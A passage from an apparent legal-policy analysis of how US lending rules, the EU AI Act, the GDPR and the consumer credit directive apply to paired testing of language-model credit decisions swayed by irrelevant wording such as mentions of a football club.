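The notice requirement is the only US rule in the table that clearly covers a cue with no link to a protected group. If a model refuses applicants for mentioning a football club, they would usually have no discrimination claim, but the lender should still give them the true reason. A paired test can show that the stated reason is incomplete but can't confirm that a notice is complete, because the model may have reacted to wording that the lender did not change in the test.

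The OCC framework's nearest equivalent to a test for irrelevant wording is a suggestion, described in the National Law Review, to consider whether a system behaves differently when given similar prompts. Greenberg Traurig also mentions adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. A bank could follow both suggestions by looking for false statements or security flaws, without ever changing the style of an application.

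Lenders may also worry that a test will produce evidence for someone who sues them. Regulation B can keep the results of a voluntary test of ECOA compliance privileged if the test creates information that the lender's loan files don't contain and the lender corrects any likely violations. Tests that use altered applications seem to fit this description, at least when they concern race, religion or another protected characteristic, but a test of stock phrases or mentions of football clubs probably wouldn't qualify.

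The AI Act comes closest to requiring a paired test. It would be hard to call a system robust if an irrelevant sentence reversed its decisions, and the thresholds that Article 9 requires could include a maximum flip rate. But the act doesn't prescribe that metric, and providers of credit scoring systems generally assess their own compliance. A provider could instead measure accuracy on past loans, which would not reveal a cue that misleads in the same way throughout those records. Technical standards under the act could specify a test for irrelevant changes.

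Under the GDPR, a lender can explain how different data would have changed a language model's decision by rerunning the application with that data. This is a paired test on a single application, though its purpose is to explain the decision rather than find errors. The lender might change only the income and debts, in which case the applicant may not learn that the letter's wording mattered. The consumer credit directive gives the lender more reason to change the wording too, because if a sentence about a football club alters the result, the assessment does not rest only on relevant financial information.
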